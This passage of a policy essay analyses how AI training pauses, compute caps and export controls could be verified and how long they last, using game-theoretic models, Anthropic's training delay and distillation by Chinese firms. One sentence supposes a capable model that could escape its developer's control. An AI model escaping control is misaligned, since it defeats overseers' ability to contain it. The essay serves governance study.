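Weak checking is enough for limits that developers would gain little by breaking, but they are probably also giving up little by keeping such limits. For example, a cap at ten times the size of the largest training run so far needs hardly any inspectors, because no developer is near it. A cap below the current frontier would slow development considerably, which would also tempt developers to cheat.

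There are exceptions, because a developer may gain little by cheating even when the harm to everyone else could be large. Leaving detailed virology protocols out of training data loses a developer few customers but could make a biological attack harder. Similarly, skimping on security for model weights saves some money and effort, but a theft could affect the whole world. Limits of this kind can be valuable even when checking is poor. But when the danger comes from general capability itself, a more capable model increases both the developer's gain and the public's risk.

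### Why a pause becomes harder to police

Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* combines breakout time and the compliance condition in one model. It adds a rival country to Gan's 18-month scenario, which ends when AI outperforms top human experts. One country is six months behind the other, and both pause frontier development near the start.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which here means picking up what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it is fast when the gap is wide and fades as the follower draws near. If the leader stops, the gap is g, the follower's own research speed is a constant a, and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month, the follower catches up after

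T = ln(1 + δg/a) / δ

Suppose diffusion initially supplies four-fifths of the follower's progress, so that δg = 4a. Catching up then takes ln 5/δ, or about 1.6/δ months. The original lead was g/(a + δg), or 0.8/δ months, which is half the time needed to catch up. A country with a six-month lead could therefore stop for about a year before its rival caught up. Gan's full model, in which research accelerates, also gives 12 months.

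But both countries' compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. A secret programme that starts later begins from the same capability with more chips, so it takes less time to reach the frozen frontier. The catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a year of honest compliance and to 5.7 after two years, although comparing the two countries' models would show no change.

Gan then asks whether both governments would choose to comply. On an invented scale, each gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances secretly and the rival never responds, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the rival advances. If inspectors catch one country cheating in time, the other restarts and both race. In the compliance condition, G is therefore 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7 and L is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, so inspectors need at least a 0.7/2.2 ≈ 32% chance of catching cheating in time.

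If monitoring detects cheating at a constant average rate of m cases a month, and the catch-up time leaves a window of w months, the chance of detection within the window is 1 − exp(−mw). With a 12-month window, a 32% chance requires an m of 0.032, or an average wait of 31 months. A shorter window requires a higher m for the same chance. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m, and each would rather race than lose more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation, so m cannot exceed about 0.056.

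| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Lowest m that deters cheating | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, shortly before the example's 36-month pause ends. If it cost twice as much, neither country would sign. With either a two-month delay in restarting or compute that doubles every three months, cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 10.9. If the agreement also requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, cooperation becomes safer and therefore more attractive, and it stays worthwhile until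 month 25.5.

Agreement is harder between rivals with similar amounts of compute. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months and would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the baseline cost of monitoring, that agreement could not begin. The US–China pause that the AI Futures Project proposes for 2035 to 2040 would extend far beyond any of these dates, so it would need much cheaper monitoring or some control on the growth of compute.

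A fixed inspection standard can go out of date in the same way. Inspectors who take ten months to find a secret programme are fast enough at the start of Gan's pause but too slow a year later. Short pauses largely avoid this problem, which is a good argument for them when checking is weak. If both countries stop for six months and the follower cheats from the first day, the leader restarts before the follower can catch up, even if inspectors find nothing. The leader would lose part of its lead, which it might mind a great deal, but it would still be ahead.

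The 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a government that makes the same calculation as Gan, but a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Someone applying Nitze's test would want better odds. Cutting the chance of success to 10% would take a starting detection rate of 0.19 a month, six times as high, and each country would lose about 5.2 to protect a gain of 1.5. In this example, the two governments can justify enough checking to make cheating unattractive, but not enough to be confident of catching it.

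### What Gan's model leaves out

Gan says there is no evidence to show how much weight the two governments should be assumed to place on survival and control, so month 18.9 illustrates a mechanism and does not predict how long a treaty would last. The leader's own opportunity to cheat is also an assumption. If that opportunity shrank as compute grew, the date could move earlier, to month 12.4.

The payoffs assume less danger than the rest of the model, in which an all-out race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the payoffs included that risk, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. The rival would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. As safety research gradually makes racing less deadly, the leader's threat to restart training becomes believable after about six months, and cooperation works from then until month 10.4.

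Gan also treats overtaking the frozen frontier as decisive. In Gan's model, though, a leader that ignored the cheating and waited out the full 36 months would still reach the final milestone first. Overtaking therefore matters only if the follower can use a temporary lead, for example for a cyberattack.

The benefits of a pause depend just as heavily on whether the first country to finish can protect the world from the other's AI. With a 24-month pause by both countries, the chance of catastrophe falls to 7% if it can, but is 79% if it can't. One-sided limits can do harm here too. If only the leader makes its researchers use models from some months earlier, a limit similar to Amodei's waiting period, the global risk rises from 80% to 87% because the follower narrows the gap just when models are most dangerous.

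The model has no false alarms or renewals, and its stock of chips grows regardless of what the governments agree, though a halt to the production of training-capable chips would slow or perhaps stop that growth. The only cost of monitoring in the model is money, but in real negotiations governments have worried more about what inspectors might learn.

### Inspectors who see too much

Arms races are expensive, and most leave both sides roughly where an agreement would have left them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states so seldom agree to limit arms. Fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, is not enough, because a state can rule out secret cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection revealed nothing of value beyond whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible without perfect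 monitoring, however strong the temptation to cheat.

Inspectors see more than what they came to check. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also shows them how to attack the base. An agreement must therefore give the monitoring side enough access to trust the agreement, but not so much that it would rather exploit what it has learned. When no level of access meets both conditions, the two sides can't reach a deal, even though both would have been better off with one.

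Suppose a government will accept inspections that give at most a 50% chance of catching it cheating. With L = 3 and G = 1, the compliance condition requires only a 25% chance, so an agreement is possible. With G = 10, it requires 77%, and the rival will not sign. A looser limit can sometimes make an agreement possible. Coe and Vaynman observe that a state allowed 100 nuclear weapons needs less watching than a state allowed none, because one extra bomb changes much less when the state already has 100.

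Their historical cases fit this fairly well. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow him. The inspections never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspectors. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

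Frontier AI looks hard to inspect without exposing secrets. Counting chips reveals few of them, but checking the methods inside a training run may require reading the code, which is what rivals most want. In Gan's terms, inspectors who took ideas home would speed up diffusion and shorten the catch-up time that the inspections were meant to protect. Data centres also hold customers' private data and, in some cases, military work. However, private companies own most of the sites, and Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less threatening where sites are civilian and much is already public. Those conditions fit the United States better than China. Tools that report only whether a rule was broken would ease the problem for both countries, if engineers can build versions that rivals trust.

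Governments sometimes choose light monitoring. In a 2026 book, Vaynman finds that political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can prompt rivals to put informal understandings in writing with little monitoring. Rivals that already expected deception tend to demand intensive verification. If this is right, Washington and Beijing, which expect deception from each other, would probably find a lightly monitored limit on training hard to accept, at least if the limit were important.

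### Delays that outsiders cannot confirm

Companies that limit themselves face the same questions with even less checking. The technology blog Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining its next model, and nobody outside will see the day it starts. Anthropic also decides when its safeguards are ready. The blog objects to the 14-day wait too, because the company draws the line between safety work and capabilities work, and has not said that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log. A reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic may have finished pretraining some models and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

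Anthropic had already told investors, in a share prospectus public since 26 October, that it had put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that this appeared among the risk factors. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth. Tech Trenches treats the two announcements as the same delay presented to two audiences, and the dates are consistent with that.

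This makes the delay more believable, although to a cynic it also makes the November essay look like recycled publicity. American law makes a company liable for material false statements in a prospectus, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did move something. A secret schedule would also have to be hidden from many staff, and another reader of StanislavKrym's post thinks somebody would blow the whistle if the company secretly raced ahead despite a public promise.

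The compliance condition supports this. If Lifland is right that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, Anthropic would gain very little by faking it, while exposure would damage trust, drive away staff and might bring lawsuits. If the loss from exposure (L) were 20 times the gain from faking (G), a 5% chance of exposure would be enough to make honesty the better choice. The postponement is believable largely because the delay is so short, which is also why it does little to slow AI. A third reader expects Amodei to keep his word unless superintelligence is only months away. By then G would be enormous, and promises that had been reliable for years might no longer hold.

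OpenAI complains instead that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. This uncertainty can stop companies from slowing down even if none of them wants to cheat. Suppose a company gets a payoff of 4 if everyone slows, 0 if it slows alone, and 2 if it races. It will slow only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that its rivals will too. If every company puts the chance at 40%, they all race, although they would all have preferred to slow down together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found a similar attitude in Anthropic's prospectus. By his reading, the company planned to bring in embedded evaluators on its own but leave the rest of pacing until the whole industry joined. A month later, Anthropic took some small further steps on its own.

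Better information could help here even without inspectors. OpenAI describes publishing its perplexity figures as a step towards a shared measure of progress. Other companies can't check the figures, which come from OpenAI's private code, but they now know what OpenAI proposes to measure and roughly how fast it says it is progressing.

### The danger of false assurance

An unchecked limit can do harm if people relax because of it. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival is cheating, and inspectors with a 32% chance of catching a cheat report that they found nothing. The chance that the rival is cheating falls only to

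(0.2 × 0.68) / (0.2 × 0.68 + 0.8) ≈ 15%

If inspectors had a 77% chance of detecting a violation, a clean report would lower the probability of a violation to about 5%. A clean report from weak inspectors leaves it at 15%, so the report is only weak evidence of compliance. An official who treats 15% as zero may cancel precautions that are still needed.

The 1972 convention on biological weapons is the standard warning about agreements without checks. It has no inspections, which the United States accepted partly because its officials thought such weapons had little military use. Soviet leaders valued them more highly and secretly expanded their programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Russia admitted the truth only in 1992, after a senior scientist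 had defected. The Americans had judged the temptation to cheat by how much they valued the weapons themselves, but it depended on how much Soviet leaders valued them. They were also fortunate that their nuclear weapons kept the Soviet advantage from being decisive.

Finding a violation does not guarantee a response either. The American think tank NIPP (2026) argues that Washington gives arms control such priority that it hesitates to accuse others of violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If so, the response time in the adequacy test may be years, however good the satellites are. The Krasnoyarsk case is a partial counterexample, since American officials publicly accused Moscow and got what they wanted, but this took six years. An AI company would have a similar reason to ignore a rival's violation if an accusation would end a pause it wanted to keep.

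The announcements of 30 November carry a mild version of the risk. NDTV's headline described a delay in one stage of one model's training as a halt in AI training. A legislator who read only headlines might conclude that the industry had the problem under control. Amodei does not encourage that conclusion, and in the same essay he warns against treating self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

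Supporters of unverified steps reply that such steps are still evidence of a company's intentions. How strong that evidence is depends on how much the company gives up by taking the step. If a company that meant to race would make the same announcement as a careful one, the announcement doesn't help tell them apart. Anthropic's transfer of staff to safety and security work is better evidence than its essay, because a company that meant to race would want those people elsewhere. The stock market's reaction is weaker evidence. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the news, but index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

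Unverified statements can also help prepare for inspections, because inspectors need a declaration to check. In the first SALT talks, the Soviet delegation would not supply figures for its own forces, and the negotiators worked from American ones. Moscow provided official numbers for the 1979 treaty. In 1987 it accepted inspectors at its missile bases under a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles. Coe and Vaynman attribute this acceptance to a change in how dangerous the two sides thought inspections would be. The earlier figures gave Moscow practice in declaring its forces, though they did not cause that change.

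Anthropic has likewise specified the month of its next run and the length of its delay in days. METR's embedded evaluators could check both against the company's records. But they could not easily show that pretraining would otherwise have begun in November unless the company also shows them the plans it made before the delay.

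## How the spread of capabilities wears down a limit

A limit on frontier training will become less effective if developers can reach the same capabilities another way, even if every party complies with it. Capabilities spread to more actors, a process called diffusion, by several routes, and the limit slows some of these much more than others.

| Route | How it spreads a capability | Effect of a limit on frontier training |
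|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Developers need less compute for the same result | Slows it somewhat, if researchers need large runs to test ideas |
| Cheaper chips | More organisations can afford a run of a given size | Almost none, unless the limit also covers chips |
| Open-weight release | Anyone can download the finished model | Fewer new models to publish; published ones stay available |
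| Distillation | A weaker developer trains on a stronger model's outputs | No newer outputs to copy; existing models still supply some |
| Theft of weights | The thief gets the finished model | No newer weights to steal; existing ones remain at risk |
| More computation at the time of use | Longer reasoning gets better results from an old model | None |

A training limit is most effective against copying, because followers eventually run out of new things to copy. It is least effective against gains from cheaper chips and longer reasoning, since these don't depend on anything new from the leaders.

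### How long a compute cap lasts

Suppose a capability takes C FLOP of training today and a cap forbids any run above K. If researchers reduce the compute needed by a factor of g each year, then after t years the capability takes C/gᵗ. Developers can train it legally once that has fallen to K, which happens after

t = ln(C/K) / ln(g)

years. The table gives the result for a capability that now takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, under a cap of 10²⁵ and under the stricter cap of 10²⁴ in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

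| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Cap of 10²⁵ FLOP | Cap of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.6 years | 5.7 years |
| 6 | 2.2 years | 3.5 years |
| 16 | 1.4 years | 2.2 years |
| 60 | 1.0 year | 1.5 years |

Tightening the cap tenfold delays the capability by about two more years if g is 3, but only about seven months if g is 60. Governments could instead hold the capability back by lowering the cap by a factor of g every year, for as long as they kept doing so. But at a g of 3, a cap of 10²⁵ would fall to about 4 × 10²² within five years. Thirteen chips could finish a run of that size in three months, and inspectors would have little hope of finding every such run.

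Letting a model reason for longer shortens these times. If longer reasoning can make up for a fivefold shortfall in training compute, developers need to close a tenfold gap instead of a fiftyfold one, and the 10²⁵ cap lasts 2.1 years instead of 3.6 when g is 3. The user pays more for each answer, which matters to a business with millions of customers but much less to someone who wants one working cyberattack.

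### Where the rates come from

The lowest rate in the table comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and other institutions. They collected more than 200 measurements of how well language models published between 2012 and 2023 predicted standard test texts. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), which makes g about 2.8. That uncertainty alone means the 10²⁵ cap could last from 2.4 to 6.6 years.

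*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined scores from many benchmarks and estimated about 6. In a rough analysis the same year, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team got figures from 16 to 60 by looking at how quickly later models matched an earlier model's benchmark score with less training compute.

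Scher's approach suits a cap in some ways, since the question is when somebody will reach a known capability with little compute. But it counts every reason that later models need less compute, including better data and training on the outputs of stronger models. Developers may also tune small models to do well on popular benchmarks, which would make the rate look higher than it is. If the cap stopped leaders from producing stronger models, the savings from training on such models' outputs would gradually shrink. The rate under a cap could therefore be well below 60, though nobody has observed the rate under those conditions.

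g could even be below 3, because algorithmic research may need frontier-scale compute. Scher cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the benefit of several of the most consequential algorithmic advances depends on the scale of training. If an advance helps large runs most, a rate measured on ever-larger models overstates the gain at a fixed 10²⁵ FLOP. A cap would also stop researchers from testing ideas at the largest scale. If the cap reduced g from 3 to about 1.7, it would last twice as long, or 7.1 years.

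But Barnett found that about half of the advances behind two well-known models needed only a handful of chips to develop, and AI systems that automate research could raise g. Scher says that it is not publicly established how far compute holds research back, and that studies of automated research disagree. For now, a government has no good basis for assuming that a cap will last five years.

### Who benefits from better algorithms

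*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better algorithms. The access effect is that more actors can afford to train a model with a given level of performance. The performance effect is that each actor can get better performance from the compute it already has. Large developers also benefit from the performance effect, so they usually stay ahead and discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Other actors reach the same capabilities later, as training models that have them becomes cheaper.

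Cheaper chips add to the access effect. If each year algorithms become three times as efficient and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation, the cost of a given capability falls about fourfold. A model that costs $1 billion to train would cost about $10 million after three years and four months. Meanwhile, the leaders spend their savings on larger runs, unless a limit stops them.

A compute cap changes this pattern. At $2 an hour for each chip, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $700 million and a run of 10²⁵ costs about $14 million. Without a cap, only a few companies could afford the larger run, so one of them would probably reach the dangerous capability first. With the cap, the capability would arrive years later, when many companies, universities and governments could afford the largest legal run. Better algorithms would still help the old leaders, and their private methods might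 keep them ahead for a while, but they could no longer use their biggest advantage, the ability to pay for larger runs. The cap would give governments more time but remove much of the warning they get when a few large developers reach a capability first.

### How far behind the followers are

Most recent estimates put Chinese developers six to twelve months behind American ones. Epoch AI finds an average gap of about seven months, according to ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk would add about two months, because Epoch dates models by their public release and American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months, and Amodei estimates six to twelve.

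Open-weight models lag by a similar amount, mostly because the best ones are Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a 2026 Epoch report that put GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. It also cites Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months for open-weight models, and says the gap could now widen to nine months. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to eight months.

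An average gap in capability can hide large differences between areas. According to ChinaTalk, China is closest in agentic coding, where a model edits files and runs tests by itself. This is worrying because the same skill is useful for automating AI research and for breaking into computers. But Tom's Hardware reports that recent Chinese models fall especially short in cybersecurity. A regulator who cared mainly about cyberattacks would need to know the gap on cyber tasks, not the average gap.

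The gap is also surprisingly small given how few chips Chinese developers have. ChinaTalk describes an estimate by IFP that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones. On past trends, that should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. As a rough check, if the leaders' effective compute grows 13-fold a year, a 16-fold advantage is worth ln 16/ln 13 ≈ 1.08 years, or 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation lets Chinese developers make up about six and a half months of that lead, though the evidence is scarce.

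ChinaTalk prefers to call the whole process "drafting", after the cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Distillation is only one part of it. Followers also read about promising methods, hear about others informally and buy training materials after the price has dropped. If one of two otherwise identical laboratories waits a few months to buy the same reinforcement-learning environments for a tenth of the price, it gets the same training for much less money.

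This kind of saving matters more as the later stages of training grow. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis for OpenAI and Anthropic. Post-training was expected to grow from about 5% of their combined compute in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026, and pretraining to shrink from 67% to 7%. If these estimates are right, a limit on pretraining alone leaves most of the leaders' training compute unrestricted, along with much of what followers copy. News reports, however, still describe pretraining as the most expensive stage.

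### What six weeks does to the gap

If the leaders stop completely for six weeks (about 1.4 months) while a follower four months behind keeps its pace, the gap shrinks by about a third, to 2.6 months. A four-month gap is near the lower end of the estimates.

If half of the follower's progress comes from the leaders' newest outputs and stops as soon as the leaders do, the follower advances only 0.7 months during the pause, which closes about a sixth of the gap. The actual effect is probably between the two cases, because the leaders' current models stay on sale during a pause and a follower four months behind still has a lot to learn from them. Dependence on the leaders would therefore slow followers more in a long pause than in a short one.

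Anthropic's postponement should have a much smaller effect than either calculation suggests, partly because its American rivals did not stop with it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei also expects the company's continuing small-scale research to make up for some, but far from all, of the delay. If the real delay is two or three days, as Lifland estimates, the postponement would close about 2% of a four-month gap.

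Companies could also continue training but hold back the finished models. If American laboratories kept each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of fresh outputs to learn from. ChinaTalk expects such delays to preserve or perhaps widen the true gap, although customers comparing released models might think China was catching up. Limits on the compute or methods of American companies would shrink the American lead but, in ChinaTalk's judgement, probably not eliminate it. That weakens the claim that the United States cannot slow down without an agreement with China. However, the conclusion rests on uncertain estimates of how much Chinese progress comes from copying the leaders, and one of the few ways to test those estimates is to see what happens when the leaders make copying harder.

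### The September accusations

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published on 8 September, makes the most serious official accusation so far. The three American security agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The agencies accept that distillation in general is a legitimate technique, but they object that the firms violated the American companies' terms of use and hid behind resellers known as transfer stations. Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation "groundless".

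According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic disclosed in February that it had found about 16 million such exchanges with Chinese firms, about 13 million of them in a MiniMax campaign that focused on agentic coding. In September it attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. These figures don't measure how much the resulting models improved. The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese firms' strategy. IFP's estimate suggests a smaller role, since a country whose models are seven months behind instead of 13 must be doing much of the work itself. Chinese companies have also made advances in efficiency, which American companies have copied.

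Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect organised copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Even so, researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved much more than slightly when they learned from these reconstructions. Coding is particularly hard to protect because a customer has to see which files the model edits and which commands it runs. A follower can copy those actions and check the code by running tests.

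If Chinese progress slowed sharply after these defences went up, it would be good evidence that distillation had mattered. There is some evidence of a slowdown, since Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reports that DeepSeek is having trouble with the defences. But the American government tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, and Zhipu, the developer of GLM, reportedly postponed releases because it had lost access to chips. It will be hard to tell which change contributed more to any slowdown.

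Better defences against distillation also make theft more attractive, as a commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out. A thief gets the original model instead of having to train a new one that is usually weaker. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer a terabyte of weights in a little over two hours. One successful theft could therefore erase a lead that a six-week pause would only have reduced. This is a good reason for any agreement on pacing to include minimum security standards.

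### Limits and export controls

Amodei wants to combine pacing with stronger export controls. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that he wants Washington to end chip sales, withhold chipmaking equipment, and crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. If American companies had a nine-month lead, they could stop for six months and still be ahead even if China kept its full speed, but a four-month lead would be too short for the same pause.

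Controlling chips makes sense because several other routes by which capabilities spread depend on them. A Chinese laboratory that learns of a better algorithm still needs chips to train with it, and one that steals a model needs chips to run it for many users. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, more electricity and harder engineering. RAND expected the controls to hurt more as clusters grew, and the figures for the next generation are consistent with that. Tom's Hardware compares 2 petaflops for Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT, in its fastest format, with 50 for Nvidia's Rubin R200 when running models.

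Controls cannot completely stop China from training frontier models, at least for now. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* judged that China has enough chips to match the largest single American training runs, despite having far fewer overall. The paper expects matching those runs to get harder, because one frontier model could need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the question, says the United States has a substantial lead in compute but a small one in models.

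Controls on chip exports face serious practical objections. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* explains that Beijing can answer new controls by restricting rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones, and that American data centres use many Chinese components. As of September, the Trump administration was open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips and had held back from harsher action against smuggling. Controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry. Beijing has avoided buying the H200 for that reason, and DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips. If China eventually makes enough of its own chips, the United States will lose this form of pressure, and inspectors who track chips through a few Western and Taiwanese suppliers will know less about where the world's chips are.

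Pairing a limit with export controls can also undermine a joint agreement, because Beijing suspects that pacing is a way to freeze the American lead, and tighter controls make that suspicion more reasonable. In his November essay, Amodei still wants to pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". The combination makes sense if the United States adopts a limit alone, since the controls protect the lead that the limit shrinks. It is harder to defend as an offer to China, which would have to accept both a ceiling on its models and a shortage of chips.

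Qian, a researcher at GovAI, has a different worry, which is that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against any limit. She asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it felt able to slow down, and none of them had a clear answer. They implied that a larger lead is always better, in which case no lead will ever be large enough. She thinks part of the problem is that people count advantages that have little effect on the frontier. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but she points out that electricity cannot replace missing chips and memory.

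Supporters of the pairing could answer her objection by specifying how large a lead would trigger delays. For example, they could propose that once American models are nine months ahead on an agreed measure, companies must accept delays of up to three months. Opponents could then argue about the number, and everyone would know when the condition had been met. No government has made such an offer so far.

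### Once others have the capability

Once anyone can download a model with a given capability, a training limit can no longer prevent that capability. Governments can still influence how much time defenders have between the first model with a new capability and the first widely available one. Pilz, Heim and Brown suggest using that time to build defences, which is possible only if the leading developers test their models and tell governments what they find.

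Suppose a new model is very good at finding security flaws, and defenders who have it can fix a fifth of the remaining flaws each month. If they have a six-month margin before attackers get a similar model, 26% of the flaws (0.8⁶) remain when that margin ends. With four months, 41% remain, and with 2.6 months, 56%.

The last two figures correspond to the gap before and after the six-week pause. A pause before training such a model delays the danger for everyone, but if followers keep their pace, it also gives defenders less time between the leader's model and the copies. Defenders would have to make up for the lost time by using older models to fix flaws during the pause. A company that trained the model on schedule, gave it only to defenders at first, and released it later would preserve more of that time. But it would also have a dangerous model on its servers sooner, where thieves could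 steal it or it could escape control. Delaying training is better if the main fear is that the leader's own model is misaligned, while delaying release and guarding the weights is better if the main fear is what attackers will do with copies.

Governments could also regulate only the newest capabilities and stop trying to hold back older ones. A rule might cover every run at least a tenth as large as the biggest so far. The threshold would rise with the frontier, so only a few companies would ever have to comply, and inspectors could concentrate on them. But each capability would soon pass out of the rule's reach. If the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer could reproduce today's best model with a run below the threshold after ln 10/ln 13.5 ≈ 0.88 years, or about 11 months. By then, society would need defences against unregulated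 models that capable. For example, hospitals, banks and software companies would need patched systems, and laboratories would need to screen orders for synthetic DNA to guard against biological weapons.

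## Whether first steps lead to stronger ones or take their place

Supporters of a loose cap or a 14-day wait often admit that it is too weak but defend it as a first step. They assume that a weak limit makes a stronger one more likely, because officials learn to run it, companies start collecting data, and rivals get used to keeping a promise. This can be called the stepping-stone hypothesis. The opposite view, the substitute hypothesis, is that a weak limit makes a stronger one less likely, because voters and legislators think the problem has been dealt with and because the low standard becomes normal.

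A limit can have both effects at once, so it is the balance that matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak limit lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 percentage point and a strong one by 10. Without the weak limit, the strong one has a 30% chance of passing, which is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 points on average. If p is the chance of the strong limit once the weak one is in place, the average reduction becomes

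(1 − p) × 1 + p × 10 = 1 + 9p

This is more than 3 as long as p is above 22%. So a weak limit that does some good by itself is worth having even if it makes the strong one somewhat less likely. But if the weak limit lowers the risk by only 0.1 points, p has to stay above 29%, so the weak limit would be harmful if it made the strong one even slightly less likely.

### How the ozone treaty grew

The best evidence that first steps can lead to stronger ones comes from the Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries and the European Community signed in September 1987. It limited CFCs, which were used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. CFCs release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Rich countries agreed to freeze their use of the five main CFCs at the 1986 level and halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries got ten extra years.

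Halving CFC emissions would not have stopped the amount in the air from growing. CFC-12, one of the most widely used CFCs, stays in the air for about a century, so roughly 1% of it disappears each year. In the mid-1980s emissions were adding about 5% a year, and half of that would still have added 2.5%. But in 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to end the use of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline up to the start of 1996. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

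The treaty scheduled reviews for 1990 and at least every four years after that, with expert panels reporting on the science and the alternatives. It also let the parties vote, by a large majority, to tighten the cuts on chemicals it already covered, and the result bound every party without a new round of ratification.

Substitutes for CFCs made the votes easier. DuPont, the largest producer, had opposed strict controls, but in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. The first cut had created a market for replacements, and companies that expected to sell them had a reason to invest and to welcome an early deadline. Some replacements still damaged ozone and others were strong greenhouse gases, so governments later had to limit those too.

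Members also had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop exporting to them. Each country that joined made it more expensive for the rest to stay out. China and India joined only after 1990, when rich countries set up a fund to help pay for the change, so trade measures don't fully explain why countries joined.

It is hard to tell how much of the tightening these features caused. Researchers flying through the Antarctic ozone hole confirmed that chlorine was responsible only around the time of the signing, and governments might have acted on that finding even under a less well-designed treaty. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that many countries' early cuts were close to what they would have chosen anyway. Montreal is also an often-cited success, and not every treaty that planned for later cuts has done as well. The 1997 Kyoto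 Protocol on greenhouse gases did so too, but the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew. In the nuclear cases, the comprehensive test ban came 33 years after the partial one and is still not in force.

An AI agreement could easily copy the Montreal Protocol's review schedule, but it would have no equivalent of the protocol's substitute chemicals, because nobody sells a safe product that does what a more capable model would do. Companies could still earn money by finding more uses for the models they have. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal. Montreal's trade rules were part of a treaty and treated all outsiders alike, whereas this threat would be made by one superpower against the other,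 and China could respond by restricting rare earths.

### When a small step satisfies people

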